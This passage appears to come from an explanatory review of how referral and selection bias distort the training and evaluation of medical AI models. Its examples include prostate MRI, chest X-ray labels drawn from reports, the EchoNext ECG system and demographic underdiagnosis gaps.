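Doctors take tissue mainly from people whose scans look suspicious, so when an AI system flags a spot that the radiologist considered harmless, it is hard to tell whether the system is right. *Multi-Center Benchmarking of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Prostate Imaging* reports that the researchers could not check the additional lesions the algorithm flagged, because doctors had not biopsied areas that looked normal on MRI.

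Langkilde, Gren and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI for prostate cancer detection in biparametric-MRI screening population data*, trained an AI system on 1,086 prostate MRI examinations from a screening trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, and tested it on another 268. When they set the system to find as many significant cancers as the radiologists did (93%), it cleared 52% of the men without such a cancer, compared with 76% for the radiologists. The system had 114 false positives. In 66 of these (58%), the radiologists had considered cancer unlikely and nobody had done a biopsy, so counting them as errors depends on no cancer having come to light later.

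This trial offers an unusually good check of that assumption. Some of the men had biopsies from all over the prostate whatever their MRI showed. Among the 288 examinations followed by such biopsies, only five involved a significant cancer in a man whose scan the radiologists had rated low-risk. Over a median follow-up of five years, 27 of the 1,354 examinations were followed by a significant cancer that the screening had not found. If the men with the 66 unverified false positives resembled the others, perhaps one or two had a significant cancer, which would barely change the comparison. More of them would have had one if the AI system had detected real signs that the radiologists missed, and five years is a short time for a cancer that often grows slowly.

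Some labels in the dataset also depended on the radiologists' judgement. Ten examinations count as free of significant cancer although a biopsy found it, because radiologists could see no lesion on the MRI when they looked again. Another 15 count as cancer without tissue evidence, because radiologists thought the biopsy had missed it. Langkilde and colleagues acknowledge that letting radiologists settle such cases favours the radiologists in the comparison.

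Other prostate studies have less direct support for their negative labels. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* counted men without a biopsy as negative if the original MRI report did not suspect significant cancer. In 90.4% of these men, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, was low for the size of their prostate, which makes significant cancer less likely but does not exclude it. *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men* followed men with normal PSA levels, including 73 who had no tissue diagnosis but whose levels stayed stable or fell for two years and whose later scans showed nothing suspicious. MRI was about as accurate among the 75 men who had a tissue diagnosis as in the whole group, though a sample this small could hide a moderate difference. The study also notes that a biopsy can miss 30–40% of prostate cancers, so two years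 of follow-up without suspicious findings may be better evidence of health than one negative biopsy.

A disease that isn't in a patient's record is most likely to be absent when a missed case would soon become apparent and someone follows the patient long enough to notice. The next section describes a similar check of assumed negatives in echocardiography data.

### Labels taken from reports

A chest X-ray dataset may have hundreds of thousands of images, too many for radiologists to label by hand. Developers therefore use a program to extract labels from the written reports, and commonly treat a finding that the report doesn't mention as absent. But radiologists write reports to answer a colleague's question. If a doctor wants to know whether a feeding tube is in the right place, the radiologist may leave out a small area of collapsed lung.

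Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, compared labels made from images with labels made from reports for 650 patients at Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images and the reports separately, without using one to label the other, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 conditions, the radiologists marked 794 findings as present on the images. Of these, 469 (59%) counted as negative in the reports, which seems to include findings the reports didn't mention. Omission depended heavily on the condition. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), 75% of the findings marked on the images did not count as positive in the reports.

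Conversely, of 618 findings that were positive in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. The 59% is therefore not simply the reports' error rate, and the radiologists often disagreed about the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on atelectasis was 0.15 when they labelled images. When they labelled reports, their agreement on the four most common conditions was between 0.80 and 0.94. Labels from reports are easy to reproduce, but this shows only that two people understand the same text in the same way.

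The labels also depend on which part of the report a program reads. For a second set of X-rays, from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, Fytas and colleagues labelled the detailed findings and the short concluding impression separately. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, at 0.31 on average, although the same radiologist had written both parts of each report. A developer who uses only the impression gets labels for what the radiologist thought worth emphasising to the referring doctor.

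The choice of label can change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked models trained first on paired images and text and then on hospital data. For atelectasis, the ranking based on image labels correlated only weakly with the ranking based on report labels (about 0.21).

### The reason for the scan

A radiologist normally knows why the doctor requested the scan. According to the senior radiologist in the Cambridge study, many of the disagreements arose because a reader didn't have the patient's history. A white patch on an X-ray may be an infection, fluid from heart failure or bleeding. A radiologist who knows the history can name one of these, but a careful reader who sees only the image may record just "lung opacity".

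For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to talk through their interpretation of 50,312 chest X-rays, and compared the readers' findings with the original reports. Readers who mentioned the patient's history or the reason for the scan agreed with the original report more often (29.4% against 24.9%). The difference was largest for pneumothorax, at 16 percentage points, and ten of the 14 categories showed no significant benefit. Sharma and colleagues note that the conditions with the largest benefit are those that the request often names or strongly implies, such as a suspected pneumothorax after a procedure.

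Most of the difference seems to come from the images, however. For 25,666 X-rays, at least one reader mentioned the history and at least one did not. Within the same image, agreement was only 1.4 points higher on average when readers mentioned it. It was higher for 29.4% of these images and lower for 26.7%. This comparison may understate the influence of the stated reason, because readers who never mentioned it may still have read it. Agreement is also a partly circular measure of accuracy. The radiologist who wrote the original report probably knew the reason too, so the same request could have led both the radiologist and the reader to the same diagnosis.

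If the request influences what a radiologist writes, the referring doctor's suspicion affects both who is scanned and how the scan is labelled. Suppose 200 X-rays show the same faint patch. For 100 of them the request mentions fever, and radiologists report pneumonia in 60. For the other 100 it mentions heart failure, and they report pneumonia in 20. The radiologists may be right, since fever makes pneumonia more likely. But a model trained only on the images doesn't have the request, so it will either learn a 40% chance of pneumonia for every such patch or use some other trace of the patient's condition in the image, such as a bedside view.

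## How well do models trained on referred patients work on everyone else?

To check a model on people who were never referred, researchers have to give them the definitive test. They rarely do, because it costs a lot and most of the results are normal. The best-documented case is EchoNext, an AI system that analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs), cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity that hospitals make for many reasons.

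EchoNext uses an ECG to estimate how likely a patient is to have structural heart disease, which includes leaking or narrowed valves, weak or thickened heart muscle, and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors normally diagnose these conditions with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and EchoNext is meant to help them decide whom to send for one. Pierre Elias's group at Columbia University and the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals published the system in *Nature* in July 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for sale in June 2026.

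### EchoNext on referred patients

According to NewYork-Presbyterian, researchers trained EchoNext on more than 1.2 million ECG-echocardiogram pairs, collected from 230,000 patients over 14 years. Every patient had an echocardiogram, the definitive test, so the researchers didn't have to guess the diagnoses of untested people. But EchoNext is meant for people who have had an ECG and no echocardiogram, and the training data include none of them.

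*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include two of EchoNext's developers, reports that EchoNext had an AUROC of 0.852 at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.80 at others. The patients at the other hospitals had also had an echocardiogram, so the drop reflects the change of hospital rather than a change from referred patients to everyone else.

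The group also compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists, who had not examined the patients or seen their medical histories. EchoNext classified 77.3% of the ECGs correctly, compared with 64.0% for the cardiologists alone and 69.2% for cardiologists who could see its result. EchoNext's sensitivity of 72.6% and specificity of 80.7%, combined with its accuracy, imply that about 42% of the ECGs came from people with the disease. Accuracy is a poor guide to performance in screening because it depends on how common the disease is. If 5% of a group are ill, calling every ECG normal would be 95% accurate.

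The largest validation appears in the company's summary of EchoNext, which the FDA (2026) published with its decision. It covers 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada. All had a doctor-ordered ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days, and 34.8% had structural heart disease. EchoNext detected 73.7% of the patients with the disease and correctly gave a negative result for 75.2% of those without it. The summary describes the study as retrospective in one place and as "prospectively enrolled" in another.

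### An independent test in Boston

Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested EchoNext-Mini, a public model of the same design that the Columbia group released with a dataset of 100,000 ECGs. They ran it unchanged on 45,878 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, using the last eligible ECG before each patient's echocardiogram. The AUROC for any structural heart disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on Columbia's test patients. For a leaking mitral valve it was 0.806 in both groups, but for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, it fell from 0.859 to 0.783.

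These patients were far from typical of people who have an ECG. Structural heart disease was present in 47.2% of them, and even among outpatients the figure was 36.9%. The median gap between ECG and ultrasound was two days, so in many cases a doctor probably ordered both to investigate the same complaint. Otabor and colleagues stress that doctors had already referred everyone in their data.

The AUROC also depends on the range of ages in the test. It was 0.790 overall, but 0.773 for patients under 65, 0.751 for those aged 65 to 79 and 0.732 for those aged 80 or over. The overall figure is higher, as it was for Zech and colleagues' pooled hospitals, because it also includes comparisons between patients in different groups. Those comparisons are easy here because the model receives the patient's age and the disease was more than twice as common in the oldest group as in the youngest. Age differences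 would raise the AUROC much less in a screening programme for people in their seventies.

The model's estimates for individual conditions were far too high. The table compares the share of patients who had each condition with the model's average predicted risk before and after a correction.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Average predicted risk | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened left ventricle wall | 22.4% | 41.9% | 21.1% |
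| Weak left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% |
| Any structural heart disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% |

The same errors appeared on Columbia's test patients, so the new hospital didn't cause them. The model behaves as if about half of patients had each condition. The correction multiplies the predicted odds of each condition by the odds of that condition in the published training data. If 5% of the training patients had aortic stenosis, a predicted risk of 40% has its odds of 2 to 3 multiplied by 5/95, which gives a corrected risk of 3.4%. The correction doesn't change the order of the patients, and a hospital can apply it without any echocardiograms of its own.

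The corrected risks are still wrong for conditions that are rarer at the new hospital than in the training data, such as fluid around the heart. The errors would be larger in people who were never referred. The estimate for structural heart disease as a whole is nearly right in Boston only because Boston's referred patients are about as ill as Columbia's.

The Boston data can also be used to check how often patients assumed to be healthy have the disease. Staff had graded the severity of aortic stenosis on only 11.5% of the echocardiograms, and the usual practice is to count a blank as healthy. Otabor and colleagues applied the guideline thresholds to the recorded blood speeds, pressures and valve areas. Of 40,606 patients with a blank, 278 (0.68%) had the disease. The assumption was therefore right for more than 99% of these patients, but it would have missed about 12% of the roughly 2,300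 patients in the cohort who had aortic stenosis. All the patients with a blank had an echocardiogram and lacked only the severity grade. The error rate could be quite different for people who have never had an echocardiogram.

For two other conditions, staff had graded only a minority of patients, and the measurements could not supply the missing grades. The AUROC for a leaking aortic valve was 0.730 when blanks counted as healthy and 0.634 among graded patients only. For fluid around the heart, it was 0.765 and 0.680. Otabor and colleagues regard each pair as an upper and a lower bound. Patients with a blank tend to get low scores from the model, so counting them all as healthy raises the AUROC. Graded patients tend to be those whose doctors had a reason to look, so even the healthy ones are hard to tell from the ill, which lowers the AUROC.

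### What a positive result means

Prevalence has a large effect on what share of positive results are right, even if the model performs equally well everywhere. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The table shows its results for 1,000 people.

| Share with the disease | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.2% (Boston test) | 378 | 106 | 78% |
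| 34.8% (FDA summary) | 278 | 130 | 68% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

Negative results also become more reliable as prevalence falls. At 47.2% prevalence, 94 of the 516 people who test negative have the condition, compared with 10 of 770 at 5%.

The company made this calculation for some of EchoNext's outputs. In the validation study, 16.4% of patients had leaking valves, and 42.2% of positive results for the condition were correct. The company estimates that 24.4% would be correct if 8.2% of patients had it, and 16.0% if 5% did. The 8.2% figure is realistic for older people. Abbaoui and colleagues cite PREVUE-VALVE, which screened Americans aged 65 to 85 in pharmacies and found moderate or severe valve disease, including narrowed valves, in 8.2%. The summary has no such estimate for EchoNext's main output, which covers any structural heart disease. With the published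 sensitivity and specificity, about 14% of positive results for that output would be correct if 5% of people had the disease.

All these estimates assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but spectrum effects probably lower sensitivity and raise specificity in people who haven't been referred. At low prevalence, the rise in specificity has more effect on the share of positive results that are correct. At a prevalence of 5%, if sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% and specificity rose from 80% to 90%, that share would rise from 17% to 27%.

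Whether 17% is good enough depends on the follow-up test and the clinic's capacity to do it. An ultrasound is harmless, so a clinic with spare capacity might accept five normal scans for each new diagnosis. That might not be acceptable if there is a waiting list, because each unnecessary scan would delay someone whom a doctor already suspects of having heart disease.

### People who had never had an ultrasound

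Elias's group also ran EchoNext silently, storing its results without showing them to doctors. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* reports that this silent deployment covered nearly 85,000 patients who had an ECG and had never had an echocardiogram. EchoNext rated more than 7,500 of them (9%) as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of the high-risk patients had their first echocardiogram, and nearly three quarters of those had structural heart disease, twice the rate among all people who have a first echocardiogram without the help of AI.

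This test is much closer to the intended use than the earlier ones, but doctors still decided who had the ultrasound. They knew which patients had breathlessness, a heart murmur or swollen ankles, and the 55% of high-risk patients they referred were probably the ones most likely to be ill. The share of high-risk results that were right could be anywhere from about 41%, if none of the other 45% had the disease, to 86%, if all of them did.

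Columbia DBMI estimates that about 2,000 more people might have been diagnosed with heart disease if everyone rated high-risk had received an ultrasound. The estimate assumes that people who weren't tested were as likely to be ill as those who were, but the published percentages give about 2,500 on that assumption. If the untested people were only half as likely to be ill, the number would be about 1,250.

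The silent deployment could not measure sensitivity, because most people with a low score presumably had no ultrasound either. Assuming three quarters of the high-risk group were ill, or about 5,600 people, EchoNext would have found 78% of all cases if 2% of the 77,500 others were also ill, but only 42% if 10% were.

The group's DISCOVERY trial invited people without previous heart imaging to have an echocardiogram, rather than relying on doctors to refer them. It found undiagnosed structural heart disease, so at least some of the disease EchoNext is meant to detect is present in patients whose doctors had not ordered a scan. The group used ValveNet, an earlier model for three valve diseases, to choose whom to invite. According to Columbia DBMI's *ValveNet*, the group built that model from 77,163 patients who had had both an ECG and an echocardiogram. The trial's participants were therefore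 also selected by a model trained on referred patients.

Choosing more people with high model scores can find more cases with fewer scans, but it makes the disease rate among participants higher than the rate among everyone eligible. Suppose 40% of the people in the top tenth of scores are ill, as are 4% of the rest. A trial that scans 50 people from each group would find disease in about 22% of participants, although the rate among everyone eligible is 7.6%. Researchers can estimate the lower rate if they know how many people each group represents and if those who accept the invitation resemble those who don't. A trial with few low-scoring participants also provides little evidence about how many ill people the model misses.

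The group is now testing EchoNext in emergency departments in the SAGE trial. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a 45-year-old man in the trial who came in short of breath after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext had rated his ECG as high-risk, and an echocardiogram then showed advanced disease of the heart muscle. He had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. His chest X-ray had been normal, so ordinary referral might well have missed him for some time. We can't tell from one case how many other people had an unnecessary echocardiogram for each patient like him.

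### A randomised trial

Other ECG models have had stronger tests on people without a known heart problem. Abbaoui and colleagues describe a trial that Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues published in 2021, with 22,641 patients who did not have heart failure. Patients were randomly assigned to usual care or to care in which doctors could see the result of a model that detects a weak left ventricle. Within 90 days, doctors had diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of the group with the model and 1.6% of the group without it, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Both groups had about the same number of echocardiograms, so doctors with access to the model seem to have chosen better which patients to test.

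Among people with a positive result from the model, doctors diagnosed a weak ventricle in 19.5% when they saw the result and in 14.5% when they did not, so ordinary care would have found most of these cases anyway. About four in five people with a positive result had no diagnosis after 90 days, though some of them may have been ill and never had an ultrasound. The share who were diagnosed is much lower than the three quarters in EchoNext's silent deployment, partly because EchoNext looks for many more conditions and its figure counts only people who had the scan. Abbaoui and colleagues add that trials of this kind have not shown that patients live longer or stay healthier.

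The evidence for models on wearable devices is similar, but there is less of it. Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI helps smartwatch ECG sensors to detect structural heart disease* reports that a model scored 92%, on a scale where 100% is perfect, with ECGs from hospital equipment, and 88% among 600 volunteers who wore a smartwatch. The researchers also tested it on a population-based study from Brazil. The four-point drop reflects both noisier recordings and a different set of people. For a related kind of model, ADAPT-HEART, Abbaoui and colleagues report that between 2 and 12 people would need an ultrasound to find one new case, depending on how common the disease is. This means that between about 8% and 50% of positive results would be correct.

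### Are low-risk people easier to classify?

A group that includes many plainly healthy people can be easier for a model to rank than a group of referred patients, so a model trained on referred patients will not necessarily rank a broader group less well. Liang, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, trained models for leaking valves on patients at a Shanghai hospital, including people without symptoms who were having routine assessments. They tested the models on outpatients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, all of whom had had an echocardiogram. The AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.754 for the mitral valve, from 0.816 to 0.714 for the aortic valve and from 0.891 to 0.771 for the tricuspid valve.

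The two hospitals differ in many ways, including their patients' ethnicity and how staff grade valves. The Boston patients were also older, averaging 62 years compared with 56, and 61% had high blood pressure. If people without a leaking valve have other heart problems, their ECGs look abnormal too, and the model has more trouble distinguishing them from people with a leaking valve. That would explain part of the drop, though Liang and colleagues did not measure this effect separately.

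The most detailed evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) asked how much a doctor could have known about a patient's risk before the X-ray, and whether models do better or worse when that risk is high. They used patients in MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray collection linked to MIMIC-IV, who had been in hospital before. For each of 13 findings, they trained a text model to predict the X-ray's label from the discharge summaries of earlier admissions. These models had AUROCs of 0.765 for a lung lesion, 0.751 for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.592 for pneumonia. The words they relied on were mostly sensible, such as "rib" and "clavicle" for fractures and the names of diuretic drugs for oedema.

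The researchers used the text model's prediction as each patient's pre-test probability and compared an ordinary X-ray model's performance in the lowest-risk and highest-risk quarters of patients. For oedema, the AUROC was 0.90 in the lowest-risk quarter and 0.812 in the highest-risk quarter. For atelectasis, it was 0.831 and 0.738. A simpler split, by whether patients' earlier notes mentioned atelectasis, gave the same pattern, with an AUROC for atelectasis of 0.831 for patients whose notes did not mention it and 0.757 for those whose notes did.

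This is encouraging for use on people at low risk, but the choice of threshold can cancel the advantage. The model generally gave low-risk patients lower scores, so when the researchers applied one threshold to everyone, it found a smaller share of the sick patients in the low-risk quarter than in the high-risk quarter, although it raised fewer false alarms there. A hospital that takes its threshold from an archive of referred patients may therefore miss more disease among people who were not referred, even if the model ranks them well.

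Two further tests removed the link between a patient's history and the label. In the first, the researchers paired each X-ray that showed a finding with one that did not, from a patient with nearly the same pre-test probability. The AUROC fell significantly for all 13 findings, including from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion and from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax. The model still did much better than chance, unlike the hip fracture model that Badgeley and colleagues tested with a similar method.

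The second test kept all the patients but gave each a weight:

w = P(Y) / P(Y | C)

Here Y is the patient's label, C is the pre-test probability, and P(Y) is how common that label is overall. Suppose 30% of all patients have a pleural effusion. Among patients with a pre-test probability of 10%, those with an effusion get a weight of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and those without get 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. Among patients with a pre-test probability of 60%, those with an effusion get 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and those without get 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75. After weighting, 30% of patients have an effusion at every pre-test probability, so knowing the history no longer helps predict the label.

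The AUROC fell for all 13 findings in this test too, but the drop was significant for only six. A smaller effect is to be expected, because matching replaces ordinary healthy patients with healthy patients whose records make them look high-risk, while weighting keeps the whole range. The weights also depend on the accuracy of the text model's probabilities, which were comparatively accurate for some findings, including these six.

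The X-ray model may partly infer a patient's history from the image, for example from signs of earlier treatment, so its score would partly reflect information doctors already have. Wang and colleagues warn that the drop could have another cause. A patient with long-standing heart failure may have an enlarged heart and hazy lungs even on a day without oedema, which makes the X-ray harder for a radiologist to classify too. Under either explanation, the model would do worse in high-risk patients and in the matched test. Separating the two would require evidence of which parts of the image the model uses, which the study did not collect.

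## Does selection explain why models do worse for some groups of patients?

The best-known evidence that medical imaging models serve some groups worse than others comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained the same kind of neural network on four sets of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford Hospital in California (223,648), NIH-CXR14, and all three combined. The network predicted disease labels and a "no finding" label, which applies when no disease label is positive. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of images with a positive disease label that the network labeled "no finding".

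In MIMIC-CXR the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid. It was often even higher for people in two of these groups, and was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In NIH-CXR14 the highest rates were for men and people over 80, but there were few images of people over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the problem persists in a newer model trained on images and text, whose underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

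The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models leaned towards calling patients in these groups healthy, as doctors do in some other areas of medicine, and were not just noisier for them. Because the datasets were large and listed no exclusion criteria, the researchers wrote that they "do not anticipate any issues with selection bias". They assumed that the images represented the hospitals' patients, which is a much weaker condition than representing everyone who is ill. About 100,000 MIMIC-CXR images had no record of race or insurance, because the patients were seen only in the emergency department. The comparison by race therefore probably leaves out many of the less ill patients.

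### The dispute over the test data

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not show where the gap came from. The experiment used random splits of each dataset, so the test data had the same faults as the training data. Suppose radiologists overlook a third of the pneumonias in one group, and the archive records those patients as healthy. A model that has learned to overlook the same pneumonias will agree with the test labels and show no gap, while a model that detects them will seem to raise false alarms in that group. The test can reveal underdiagnosis only if its labels are right, but then the training labels are right too, and the model can't have learned the bias from them.

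Differences in how common disease is could also produce the gap. In CheXpert, the share with "no finding" is 7% among white women over 40 and 9% among Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it is 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women. A model that has learned this pattern will predict "no finding" more often for young women, so a single threshold will miss more of their disease. The labels were also unreliable. The program that extracted them from reports had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when checked against radiologists' annotations.

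Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) objected in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* that researchers have to account for other differences between groups before attributing a gap to the group itself. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques in *Nature Medicine* the same year. In their original paper, they had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases. They had also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if a disease is rarer in one group, because patients whom a model wrongly calls healthy are at a disadvantage whatever the reason. That is a good argument against using such a model to decide who sees a doctor first, but a developer still needs to know the cause of the gap to choose a remedy.

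### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Suppose again that two groups are equally ill, and that doctors scan people in group A more readily than people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill people | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| People scanned | 400 | 200 |
| Ill people among those scanned | 90 (22.5%) | 80 (40%) |
| Ill people never scanned | 10 | 20 |

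*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) divides the ways a dataset can mislead a model about a group into three kinds: disparities in prevalence, presentation and annotation. Unequal referral can produce all three.

A prevalence disparity is a difference in how common the disease is in the data, such as the 22.5% and 40% here. Suppose an image is four times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one. A patient with that image has a 31% risk of disease in either group, but a model that can tell the groups apart will estimate 54% for A and 73% for B. The disparity makes the scores too high for B relative to A, so a single threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed cases in B, even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group.

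If selection created the difference in prevalence between groups, resampling the training data to equalise prevalence would help, as could training the model to ignore features that reveal the group. These remedies do harm when the difference is real. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that ignores signs of age in a brain scan will predict the disease less well. An archive can look the same in both cases, so Jones and colleagues advise developers to ask whether the difference will still exist where the model is used.

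Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when selection distorts the risks a model predicts, assuming that the model knows the patient's group and fits its data perfectly. The predicted risks stay correct if selection depends only on the group or only on the image. If selection depends only on the disease, patients with the same score still have the same risk in every group, but it isn't the risk the model predicts. If selection depends on the disease and also on the group or the image, patients with the same score can have different risks in different groups. Referral in the example depends on both disease and group, and the model overstates the odds of illness by a factor of 2.6 in group A and 6 in group B.

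A presentation disparity is a difference between groups in how the disease looks. Jones and colleagues give the example of regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of an illness. Suppose that 200 of A's scanned patients are just like B's 200, and that the other 200 have milder signs, with 10 of them ill. A model detects 85% of the ill patients with clear signs and 40% of those with mild signs. It raises false alarms for 30% of the healthy patients who resemble B's and 10% of the other healthy patients. Its sensitivity is then 80% in A and 85% in B, and its false positive rate is 18% in A and 30% in B, although it performs the same on similar patients from both groups.

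Accuracy figures for the two groups are therefore not comparable. More images of B's usual patients would not help the model with mild cases, and preventing it from recognising the group would not add mild cases to the data. Jones and colleagues doubt that any current method can correct an unfair presentation disparity in general, and recommend collecting better data. In the example, that means scanning the 200 people in B whom doctors would have scanned had they been in A. A biological difference, such as how breast cancer appears in men and women, needs no correction, and telling the model the patient's sex may even help.

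An annotation disparity is a difference in how people or programs label the same disease. Disparate censorship is one source. If everyone without a scan counts as healthy, the recorded prevalence is 9% in A and 8% in B. Jones and colleagues describe a program that reads English radiology reports more accurately than Spanish ones, so patients' labels depend on where they live. Testing may not reveal this kind of disparity, because the test labels contain the same errors. Resampling only repeats the wrong labels, so the usual remedy is to relabel all the images by one consistent rule.

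In the prevalence and presentation examples, the group that doctors scan less readily has more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite in underserved groups. If doctors refer these groups less readily, as much of the US evidence suggests, a strict referral threshold can't by itself explain the underdiagnosis gap. Another kind of selection may outweigh it. For example, people without a family doctor may go to an emergency department with mild complaints, which would make their group look healthier in the archive. The high share of young Black women with "no finding" in CheXpert fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Labels that miss disease in underserved groups would also push a model toward underdiagnosing them.

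### Worse ranking or a badly placed threshold?

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, asked whether models rank patients less well in some race groups or only make different errors at a shared threshold. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 chest X-ray findings on the embeddings from each of nine public image encoders, which gave 117 models, each with one threshold for all patients. The table shows how many models had a significant gap between race groups, and the median gap between the highest and lowest group false positive rates.

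| Test patients | Models with a gap in AUROC | Models with a gap in false positive rate | Median gap, per 100 X-rays without the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 40 | 117 | 21 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 | 107 | 12 |
| CheXpert | 0 | 54 | 6 |

Pooling the hospitals' data made the gaps look larger. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so some of the difference between race groups was a difference between hospitals.

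The groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding, compared with 28% of white patients'. It detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' X-rays that showed it, compared with 70% of white patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had taken this trade-off as evidence of underdiagnosis, but it also appears whenever one group's scores are lower overall, for whatever reason.

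The gap remained when the encoder was trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each race category, and even when the encoder was untrained. The cause is therefore unlikely to be the encoders' training, which leaves the patients, their images and the labels. Lotfinia and colleagues don't claim to have identified it. A difference in prevalence would produce this pattern, but so would differences in severity, as the example of groups A and B shows. They also can't rule out a modest gap in ranking, because the median AUROC gap in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060 and a gap had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant. AUROC did differ between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, though, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

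Another way to separate the causes is to build a test set in which disease is equally common in every group. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with NIH-CXR14, taking 72 images for every combination of sex, age band, finding and whether the finding was present. Prevalence in the test set can't explain any remaining gap, but differences in severity could, because 72 images of pleural effusion in young women may show smaller effusions than 72 in old men. The model may also have learned different prevalences for each group in training.

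The largest gaps in performance may not be between races, sexes or age groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to group X-rays on which a model performed similarly. In CheXpert, it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most had around 90%. The groups matched visual features of the images, not the patients' demographics. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the prevalence of an enlarged heart in such groups ranged from 8% to 61%, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. The AUROCs suggest that some groups are harder to classify, though only one group's AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

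### Image acquisition, body size and sample size

Researchers blame unrepresentative data more often than any other cause. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that unrepresentative data accounted for 38% of the instances of bias collected from the literature, but notes that these percentages don't measure how much each cause contributes to the gaps in performance between groups.

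There is fairly good evidence that the X-ray view partly causes these differences in performance. *CLARiTy* (2025), a model tested on NIH-CXR14, had an AUROC about 0.02 lower for AP images than for PA images, while its gap between men and women was at most 0.003. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter had earlier reduced an underdiagnosis gap between race groups by setting a separate threshold for each view. In their own data, though, the gap in false positives within hospitals was significant in 114 models and remained so in 102 when they compared only X-rays with the same view. The view also results partly from selection, because it reflects how ill the patient was.

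Some models perform differently depending on a patient's body size, though this effect is hard to separate from that of disease. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) found that Sybil, which predicts lung cancer from a CT scan, did worse for thinner participants in the National Lung Screening Trial. Emphysema, a form of lung damage, was more common in these participants (47%) than in heavier ones (32%). Sybil's gap shrank when the researchers excluded people with emphysema, but another model's gap did not seem to come from any such difference in disease. Studies of body size also have a selection problem. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that only 70.4% of MIMIC-CXR patients have a recorded body mass index, and that these patients tend to have had more scans.

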